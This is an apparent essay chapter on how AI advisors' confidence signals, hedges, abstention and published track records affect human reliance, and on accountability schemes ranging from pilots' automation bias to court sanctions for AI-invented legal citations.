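The ability to tell which answers are wrong is called discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of it and finds that models' confidence signals mostly score an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* scored 0.56. These figures come from different models and questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models have information about their own errors that their wording leaves out.

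Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, then showed people its answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For the three models, all now outdated, internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance (0.5). Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

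### Hedges that match the model's confidence

In further experiments with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues added phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" to the model's explanations. People gave higher estimates of the model's accuracy when the wording was more confident. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

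However, their own answers did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, which included high school physics and world history. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

A warning that an answer may be wrong is useful only to someone who has a better alternative. If the user in the earlier example could get only 35% of the questions right alone, they should follow advisor A even on the answers it gives with 50% confidence, because 40% of those are right. The display would correctly show this user which answers to doubt, but it would not change what they should do.

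The experiment may still understate the effect of hedges that match the model's internal confidence. Participants saw each kind of wording equally often regardless of that confidence, so they could not learn that the hedges meant anything. A user who saw reliable hedges every day might take them more seriously.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how people respond when an AI's answers express uncertainty. In 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw an AI search engine's answers, four of which were correct. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems." For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems." All participants could search the internet.

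People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They were also more accurate, with 72.8% of their answers correct compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who worked without the AI got 74.2% correct, at least as good as any group that used it.

The next table shows how often people's final answers were correct when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The figures are estimates from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

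| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person version, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person version, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal version, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal version, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have reminded people to check. People reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without. They could find the right answer by searching, but someone who receives a hedged forecast of next year's house prices cannot.

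A first-person hedge raised users' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. On these figures, hedges placed at random help overall only if the AI is wrong on more than about 26% of questions. Kim's AI was wrong on half. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same hedges would lower accuracy by about 2 points. To get the gain without this loss, a developer has to put the hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong.

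People who saw a wrong answer did worse than people who had no AI, even when the answer included hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that users relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

### Percentages, labels and highlights

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested several displays at once. Each of 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly saw a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. With the answer, some people saw a label giving high or low confidence, some saw a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, and others saw source icons, with or without a sentence about how far the sources agreed. A comparison group saw only the answer.

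The displays had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Ratings for right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, at 3.77 and 3.62, so readers barely distinguished a correct drug dose from one five times too high.

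The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 points when it was right, and the kind of display no longer made any difference. This is unsurprising, because people who know whether an answer is right don't need a display. It would be more useful to know whether they would trust the same display on the next question. Participants were also judging somebody else's conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would act on the advice.

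Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the displays were weak. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. For that user, even an accurate "85%" could increase overreliance. Saying "about 15 of 100 answers like this are wrong" might avoid some confusion, though Warren and colleagues did not test that wording.

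Highlighting doubtful words could show people which part of an answer to check. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In another study they cite, programmers finished tasks faster when the system highlighted the code they were most likely to need to edit. Highlights may suit programming better than forecasting because programmers can often test a suspicious line of code immediately, while every part of a forecast may depend on the same doubtful assumption.

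### Declining to answer

An AI that declines to answer gives the user nothing to follow, so it can protect people who ignore percentages and hedges. But it also withholds right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut this to 5%. Out of 100 questions, the model would decline more than 60 and give at most about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones, compared with 75 and 25 before.

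Whether answering selectively is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, answering everything is worth 75 − 25*k* and answering selectively is worth about 37 − 2*k*. Selective answering is better when *k* is above about 1.7. It would be worse for pub trivia but probably better for drug doses, provided that a patient who gets no answer asks a pharmacist instead of guessing.

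If the AI had stayed silent, Marcoccia and colleagues' participants might also have tried the film questions themselves or admitted that they didn't know. But users would miss more correct answers if a usually accurate AI stayed silent.

### Users who want cover or comfort

A confidence display is most likely to help someone who wants the right answer, can act on a warning and has a better source of advice available. Someone who uses advice to avoid blame would welcome high numbers and care little whether they were calibrated. A manager who can show that the forecasting system reported 92% confidence has a better excuse than one who can show only the forecast. The excuse works even if the 92% is badly inflated, as long as the people assigning blame don't know that.

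Low confidence scores could protect people who override the AI. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice could point out that it was only 55% confident. In the radiology study, mock jurors placed no extra blame on a doctor for missing a brain bleed the AI had flagged if they knew that half the AI's alarms were false. Those jurors learned the AI's overall error rate, not its confidence about one scan, so the comparison is only suggestive. If confidence scores have the same effect, displaying them would free people who follow the AI because they fear blame for overriding it, but would also give better excuses to people who follow it for protection.

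Developers can also use hedges to avoid blame. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, one participant thought it was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong." A company that wanted this protection could put a warning on every answer. Users would then have less excuse for following bad advice, but the warnings wouldn't help them tell which answers needed checking.

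An honest display of confidence may also be less comforting than a confident answer. One of Warren's interviewees said that high confidence would not be enough for questions about their own health, and that they would want 100%. No honest system can promise that about a prediction. A worried person who reads that a lump is 80% likely to be harmless may feel worse and ask again, perhaps rephrasing the question until the number rises. Others may find a number more reassuring than vague advice to see a doctor, especially if it is 99%. These experiments measured trust, accuracy and choices but not relief, so they don't show which reaction is more common.

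### Moving to a surer advisor

If users leave an AI that expresses uncertainty, its developer will have a reason to stop it from doing so. Kim and colleagues found some sign that users might leave. When participants rated how much they wanted to use the system on a five-point scale, the version with first-person hedges scored 2.91, compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges and 3.36 for the version with impersonal hedges. The first-person hedges clearly made people more accurate, but they also made people less willing to use the system. However, participants could not switch to another chatbot, so the study does not show whether those who gave lower ratings would have left.

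People may object more to a hesitant manner than to a stated probability. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in which participants preferred confident advisors but generally rated uncertain advice, such as a probability or a range of outcomes, at least as highly as a definite prediction. These results suggest that a chatbot could say "there is a 70% chance of rain" in a plain, assured way without losing users, but might lose some by saying "I'm not sure, but it might rain."

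*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who do poorly on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who do well tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems fairly certain. The paper also reports that advisors who made several predictions could look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. By that finding, advisor A in the earlier example would look more expert than advisor C. A developer could also make an AI look more expert by varying its confidence numbers without knowing which answers were doubtful.

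Competition could therefore favor honest displays or inflated ones, depending largely on whether users find out about errors. In Warren's study, learning that an answer was wrong lowered participants' trust far more than any display had raised it, and slightly more when the display had shown high confidence. Sah's participants punished a confident advisor whose errors they saw, but preferred a confident advisor when they got no feedback. A developer can overstate its chatbot's confidence with little risk of losing users if the chatbot mostly answers questions they never check or makes forecasts that can't be checked for years.

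## Publishing an AI advisor's track record

Users who can't check an AI's answers could still learn how good it is if someone else checked them and published the results. A track record is a scored history of an advisor's predictions on a stated kind of task. An overall score can help users decide whether the advisor is worth consulting at all, but not which of its answers to doubt.

### What a usable record needs

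Suppose a company sells an AI that predicts which products a shop will run out of in the coming week, and advertises that it is right 90% of the time. That figure means little without a comparison. If only 8% of products run out in a typical week, someone who always predicts that nothing will run out is right 92% of the time. The AI is less accurate than that, though it could still be useful if it correctly predicts some of the shortages. A comparison with the shopkeeper's own predictions would be better, because those are what the AI would replace.

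The company must also finalize its predictions before the week begins. Otherwise its staff can count "stocks may tighten" as a successful prediction if a shortage occurs and as a general remark if it doesn't. Testing a new model on old sales has a similar weakness, because the developers may have adjusted the model until it fitted those sales.

The company should choose a scoring rule before it sees the results. The share of right answers may be enough for yes-or-no predictions. For probabilities, the Brier score has the advantage that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really think. If a forecaster thinks a product has a 70% chance of running out, stating 70% gives an expected score of

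0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Stating 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. Exaggerating therefore worsens a forecaster's average score under this rule.

Leaving out cases can make almost any advisor look good. The company might report only the ten clients out of forty with the best results, or drop the weeks before Christmas as unusual. The record should show how often the AI gave no prediction, since an AI that answers only easy questions can score well but be of little use on hard ones.

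Even an honest record may cover a different task or an older system. A shoe shop can learn little from results in supermarkets, and an update to the model can make last year's results obsolete. Epic's figures for its sepsis model had this kind of problem because they used Epic's own definition of sepsis.

### How many predictions it takes

Short records are unreliable even when they meet all these requirements. If one advisor is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and each makes ten predictions, the worse advisor will score higher about 24% of the time and tie about 17% of the time.

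To compare two advisors properly, statisticians usually set two conditions. If the advisors are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time, which is called the significance level. If a difference of the stated size exists, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which is called its power. For advisors with accuracies *p* and *q*, the number of predictions needed from each is about

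*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For accuracies of 70% and 60%, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The number rises steeply as the advisors get closer:

| Accuracy of the two advisors | Predictions needed from each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | about 30 |
| 70% and 60% | about 350 |
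| 70% and 65% | about 1,370 |

Someone who gets one checkable prediction a week from each advisor would need almost seven years to collect 350 from each. The developers would probably have replaced both advisors long before then. A developer with thousands of users could collect as many in a day if it could find out how each one turned out.

Fewer predictions may be enough if both advisors answer the same questions, because the questions on which they do equally well no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose they are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, as two systems trained on similar data might be. The comparison would then need about 155 questions, which would still take one user three years.

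A user with little experience of an AI should usually give more weight to a long published record than to their own observations, as long as the record covers the same task. In 2019, Yin and colleagues studied how people combine a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe, using laypeople who predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. According to *First Impressions* (2026), both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust. Yin and colleagues also found that the effect of the stated accuracy could change depending on what people observed. A few memorable failures might therefore outweigh a record based on thousands of cases.

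### Telling people how accurate the AI is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people learn an AI's score. It gave 545 Americans transcripts of the 1950s television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. They earned $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

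The guesses came from a system based on GPT-4. The researchers picked transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. They told about half the participants its score.

| AI's accuracy | Told the accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from own first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
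| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | about +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 points |

People who did not know their AI's score relied on all three AIs about equally. On average, they expected the AI to be right on three transcripts out of five, whichever AI they had. The worst AI made them less accurate than they had been alone, and disclosing its score prevented that loss.

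Yet people with the worst AI ended up about equally accurate whether or not they knew its score, at 25% and 26%. The informed group had happened to make worse first guesses. Comparing each group with its own first guesses accounts for that, but the case for disclosure would be stronger if the informed group had also finished ahead. With the 40% AI, the informed group did finish ahead, by about 6 points, although neither group's change from its first guesses was significant.

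Disclosure did not help people make better use of the best AI. They were right about 37% of the time alone and would have been right 60% of the time if they had always followed it, but they finished at 46% to 48%. This is likely because they also rated their own chance of being right at about 60%, so the AI's score did not look better than theirs. Telling them their own accuracy might have helped, though the study did not test this.

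The participants also had better information than a real track record could provide, because the score they saw was for the same five transcripts they were given. A published record would have shown the system's accuracy on all 132 transcripts in the researchers' collection, which was 56%. Someone who relied on that figure for the transcripts on which the system scored 20% would have expected almost three times as many correct answers as it gave.

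Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's guesses, but in ordinary life people choose whether to ask for them. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and others that offered people a lie-detection algorithm without telling them it was right 67% of the time. Only a minority used it, and those who did almost always followed its predictions. A track record may therefore have the most effect if people see it before they decide whether to consult an AI.

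### Stating the risk of error

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the AI performed worse than its users. In the first of three experiments, 175 students looked at images of tissue and judged whether each showed a made-up disease by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI labeled 60 of the images and got ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

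On those ten images, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time. The rate was 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who had read neither. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize the risk of error than the accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Of the earlier experiments they cite, one found that the wording affected people's use of an automated aid, and others found that it did not.

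Students who were given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true rate was 17%. The other two groups estimated 27% and 35%. Yet the students given no figure followed more of the AI's mistakes than the other groups did. An overall error rate does not show where the errors are. A record broken down by type of image would have shown this, because the AI was always wrong on one type and always right on the other five.

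The other two experiments replaced the figures with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In one, with 198 people, those who saw the warning made errors on about 17% of the images the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who did not. In the other, with 243 people, the warning had little effect while the AI was on. The error rate was 32% with the warning and 35% without it, whereas people who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of the same images.

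After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had seen the warning made errors on 15% of such images, compared with 24% for people who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for people who had never used it. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, so it is only weak evidence that the warning kept people from learning the AI's mistakes.

Across all 60 images in the third experiment, people working alone were right about 97% of the time and the AI 83% of the time, so participants would have done best to ignore the AI. A track record needs a human comparison because "80% correct" can read as a recommendation even when people do better without help. Unlike people who receive forecasts, these participants could also check the AI's label by looking at the image.

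### What happened with investment funds

Investors have had published track records for decades and often use them badly. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, found that investors put disproportionately more money into funds that had done very well in the previous period. High past returns are a poor guide to future returns, and US fund advertisements that quote them must warn that past performance does not guarantee future results.

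In *Worthless Warnings?*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested that standard warning and found that it did not make people less willing to invest in an advertised fund or lower the returns they expected from it. A stronger warning that high returns generally do not persist worked better. The standard warning is only that success might not continue, which few investors would dispute.

Fund returns are easy to score and compare, but investors still go wrong, mainly by mistaking luck for skill. AI rankings could encourage the same mistake. Suppose a website tests 20 AI systems on 100 questions each, and every system has a 60% chance of getting each question right. By luck alone, the top system will typically score about 69%. A user who picks it for that score should still expect it to get only about 60% of new questions right.

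The students who bought coin-flip predictions after a streak of correct ones made a similar mistake. A website that lists this month's best advisors could therefore increase reliance on advisors with no skill. It could reduce the risk by stating how many systems it tested and the margin of error, which is about 10 percentage points either way for a score based on 100 questions. Retesting the top system on new questions would be better.

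Fund companies can also close or merge their losing funds and advertise the ones that did well. AI developers usually have better reasons for retiring old models, but a new model's record still starts without the old model's errors.

Finance may be an unusually hard case, because investors compete to use the same information and a successful strategy can stop working once others copy it. An AI that reads medical scans doesn't face that competition, so its accuracy should last longer unless the patients or the scanners change.

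### Hurricane forecasts

Weather agencies show that scoring can work. During each storm, the US National Hurricane Center regularly forecasts the storm's position and wind speed at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. The error in a track forecast is the distance between the predicted position and the actual one. The center also compares its errors with those of a simple statistical model based on the storm's recent behavior and records of past storms.

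The same scoring can compare an AI with the official forecasters. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts did.

One season is a small sample, especially for five-day forecasts, because many storms do not last that long. Forecasts made a few hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so 40 forecasts of one storm provide much less evidence than one forecast for each of 40 storms. But the scoring continues, and a lead due to luck should shrink as more storms form.

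The center's forecasters can consult AI models when they write their own forecasts. In 2025, they could have predicted storm paths more accurately by giving DeepMind's model more weight. In hindsight, they relied on it too little, which nobody could have measured without the scores. But during the season, they could not have been sure which model would be most accurate.

### Chatbots and hiring tools

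Other AI advisors lack some of the conditions that make hurricane forecasts easy to score:

| | Hurricane model | Chatbot | Medical prediction tool | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed in advance | Yes | Only if someone saves a definite answer | Yes, if the software logs it | Yes, if the software logs it |
| Outcome known | Within days | Often never | Usually, but treatment may change it | Mostly for people the employer hired |
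| Comparison available | Official forecasts and a simple model | Rarely | Doctors' own decisions | Rarely |
| Similar cases to score | Many each season | Few for any one kind of question | Thousands in a large hospital | Few at most employers |

Chatbots answer too many kinds of question for one accuracy figure to be useful. If half of a user's questions are about tax and half are about health, a chatbot that is right 98% of the time on tax and 72% on health is right 85% overall. A user who went by that figure would trust the tax answers too little and the health answers too much. Developers could publish separate records for tasks with quick, clear outcomes, such as predicting next week's sales. They can't easily do the same for advice about whether to change careers, since nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out.

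A hiring tool makes definite predictions, but the employer mostly sees how the people it hired turned out. Suppose 80% of the people an AI recommends do well in the job, and 75% of applicants chosen at random would too. The AI then adds only 5 percentage points. To measure that difference, the employer would have to hire some applicants at random. By the formula above, it would need about 1,090 hires in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few employers hire that many people for one kind of job. A vendor could combine results from many employers, but they may be filling different jobs and may define doing well differently.

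### The US rule on medical prediction tools

Medical tools come closest to hurricane models, and US hospitals have had a legal right to some of the information a track record needs. Since January 2025, developers of certified health records software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they offer, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The list includes how the developer validated the tool, how well it performs and its known limits. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the requirement applied only to developers that chose to offer predictive tools.

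The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency in charge, published a final rule on October 28, 2026 that removes that certification requirement. The rule takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Developers can still publish the information afterward.

ONC once promoted the requirement. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" When ONC later proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the final rule by saying that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the burden on developers discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a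 matter for other federal rules.

ONC has a point, since a busy doctor probably won't study a validation report before answering an alert. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the real readers are the hospital staff who choose tools and check their safety. These staff can reject a tool before any doctor sees it, so evidence that doctors ignore the information is a weak reason to withhold it from them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 items in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large supplier.

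The old requirement did not guarantee a good track record, because developers supplied the figures and a hospital's own patients might differ from those the figures were based on. Mass General Brigham's hidden test of Epic's second sepsis model avoided both problems and kept the predictions from influencing treatment. The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but those would not replace a local test either.

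Hospitals and governments can also record how often people override a tool. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all those cases, since it may have left doubtful requests to people. But anyone considering such a tool would want to know how much of its output reviewers change.

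### Letting other people see the record

A private record will not deter someone who follows an AI's advice to avoid blame. Arrow's general already knew that the monthly weather forecasts were worthless and wanted them anyway. A public record could have more effect, because the people who assign blame can use it to judge whether following the advice was sensible.

The radiology study suggests that jurors would consider a published track record, since those who learned the AI's error rates were more lenient toward the doctor. Publishing these records might therefore make it legally safer to follow a good AI and to override a poor one. Managers who rely on a poor AI for protection would then have a reason to keep its record private.

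## Holding users, employers and developers accountable

A manager who benefits from a poor AI has little reason to act on its published record unless ignoring it has consequences for the manager. Courts, legislatures and employers can impose consequences on the person who follows bad advice, the organization that uses the advisor or the company that built it. But accountability can also make people defer more to the AI, depending on what they have to answer for and to whom.

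### Expecting to explain a decision

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on what happens when people expect to justify their judgments to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares how people reached their judgment. Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

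An earlier experiment found that the effects of accountability depend on the audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on capital punishment and three other political issues. Some expected to defend their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose opinions they didn't know, while others answered anonymously. People who knew the audience's views moved their own closer to those views. People who hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know what the audience believed thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

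The experiment asked about political opinions, which have no right answers, so it does not show that complex thinking made anyone more accurate. But it does suggest a problem for employers. When a hospital has just bought an AI and praised it to the staff, doctors know that the hospital favors it. If they must justify their decisions to the hospital, the easiest way is to agree with the AI.

### Accountability in the cockpit

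Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's prompts instead of looking for information. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite better evidence. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The same team had reported a similar benefit in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

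The result did not carry over to professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights, and the accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The imposed accountability may have added little because professional pilots already answer for their mistakes every day.

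Reminding people of their responsibility may do even less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment on hiring with AI help. Telling participants that they were responsible for the final decision did not improve their choices, whereas telling them about the AI's error rates and biases did. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Telling people they are responsible does not require them to explain their decisions to anyone, so the result is little evidence about whether accountability works. Employers may still be tempted to use such reminders because they cost nothing.

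### Judging the process or the outcome

Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant against an AI's advice, and the applicant defaults. Under outcome accountability, the bank counts the default against the officer. Under process accountability, the bank judges how carefully the officer made the decision, regardless of whether the applicant repays. It might ask whether the officer checked the applicant's income and what information the officer had that the AI lacked.

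*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how both outcome and process accountability can go wrong. People judged by outcomes may copy everyone else's forecast, reasoning that "they can't fire all of us." They may also take on easy questions to raise their scores, or reclassify errors as "almost right." At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers whose bonuses depended on rising earnings changed the timing of shipments to produce them. Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which staff put their effort into looking rigorous. For example, an officer could satisfy the process by ticking a box marked "I considered the AI's limitations" on every form without considering them.

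Forecasting provides some of the best evidence on whether it works better to hold people accountable for their accuracy or for their reasoning. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning or both. They scored each group's average forecast with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

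| People answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 |
| Reasoning | 0.330 |

People held accountable for their reasoning wrote explanations that were more helpful to other forecasters. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, but the researchers recruited it differently and gave it no feedback, so accountability may not explain the whole gap in scores.

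Earlier laboratory studies had mostly favored process accountability, but they used tasks with a known right method. Nobody knows the right method for forecasting a missile test, so rewarding people for following recommended steps may hold them back. The tournament also scored people on as many as 137 questions, which reduced the effect of luck. A court or hospital that reacts only after a disaster judges people by a single outcome that is usually very unlucky.

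Outcome penalties can increase deference if overriding the AI is what gets punished. Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI is wrong about an applicant. If the officer follows the AI and it is wrong, the bank imposes a penalty *F*. If the officer overrides it and it was right, the penalty is *O*. The expected penalty is *pF* for following and (1 − *p*)*O* for overriding, so overriding is safer for the officer when

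*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

With equal penalties, the officer should override whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times the penalty for mistakenly following the AI, the threshold rises to 80%, and an officer who is 70% sure that the AI is wrong will follow it anyway. Doubling both penalties leaves the threshold at 80%. Harsher discipline would give the officer more reason to investigate without making the officer any more willing to trust the result over the AI. The extra blame that mock jurors placed on radiologists for disagreeing with a correct AI has the same effect as a high *O*.

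Some employers have penalized staff for departing from an AI's predictions, without waiting to see who was right. In 2023, STAT reported that UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target leaves a nurse almost no room to extend a stay when she can see that a patient isn't ready to go home. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not decide coverage.

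### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have punished users of AI more often and more publicly than any other institution has. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they first stood by the cases when challenged and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely for refusing to correct the record promptly.

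Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 such cases worldwide by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Not every entry records a punishment. In October, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Those sums include legal costs as well as fines.

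Individual penalties vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay a $1,000 fine and take a three-hour course. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000. The largest sum that Vaquill AI found was about $110,000.

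The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. That month, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubted that better detection explained the increase, because searchers had found so few cases from 2023 and 2024. The growth still doesn't prove that sanctions failed. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 100,000 the next, and the number with invented cases rose from 100 to 500, the error rate would have halved from 1% to 0.5%. Nobody knows how many briefs AI helps to write. Hicks cites a survey in which the share of law firms' summer associates who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year, but that figure doesn't measure how much each of them used it.

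The count began to fall in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits this mostly to better AI, but some of the decline may reflect delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases, including 117 from the unfinished last quarter, from the database's total leaves about 940 from earlier years. In mid-December 2025, the database had only 690. The last two weeks of that year can hardly account for the other 250, so searchers seem to have found many 2025 cases months later. If they eventually find 20% more cases for the third quarter of 2026, most of the decline will disappear.

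It is also unclear how much a typical fine deters anyone. Suppose that checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, that AI invents something in one brief in 20, and that a court notices half the time. The expected fine is

0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75

With these invented numbers, a lawyer who cared only about fines would skip the check until the typical fine reached $12,000. Lawyers also fear for their reputation and license, which probably matter more than the fines. People representing themselves have no license to lose, and many may never have heard of the sanctions.

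Courts are more lenient with people who admit mistakes. In a case that Vaquill AI describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter had the lawyer taken responsibility. This is a sensible use of process accountability because it encourages lawyers to correct errors before a judge relies on them. Some courts also specify the process in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

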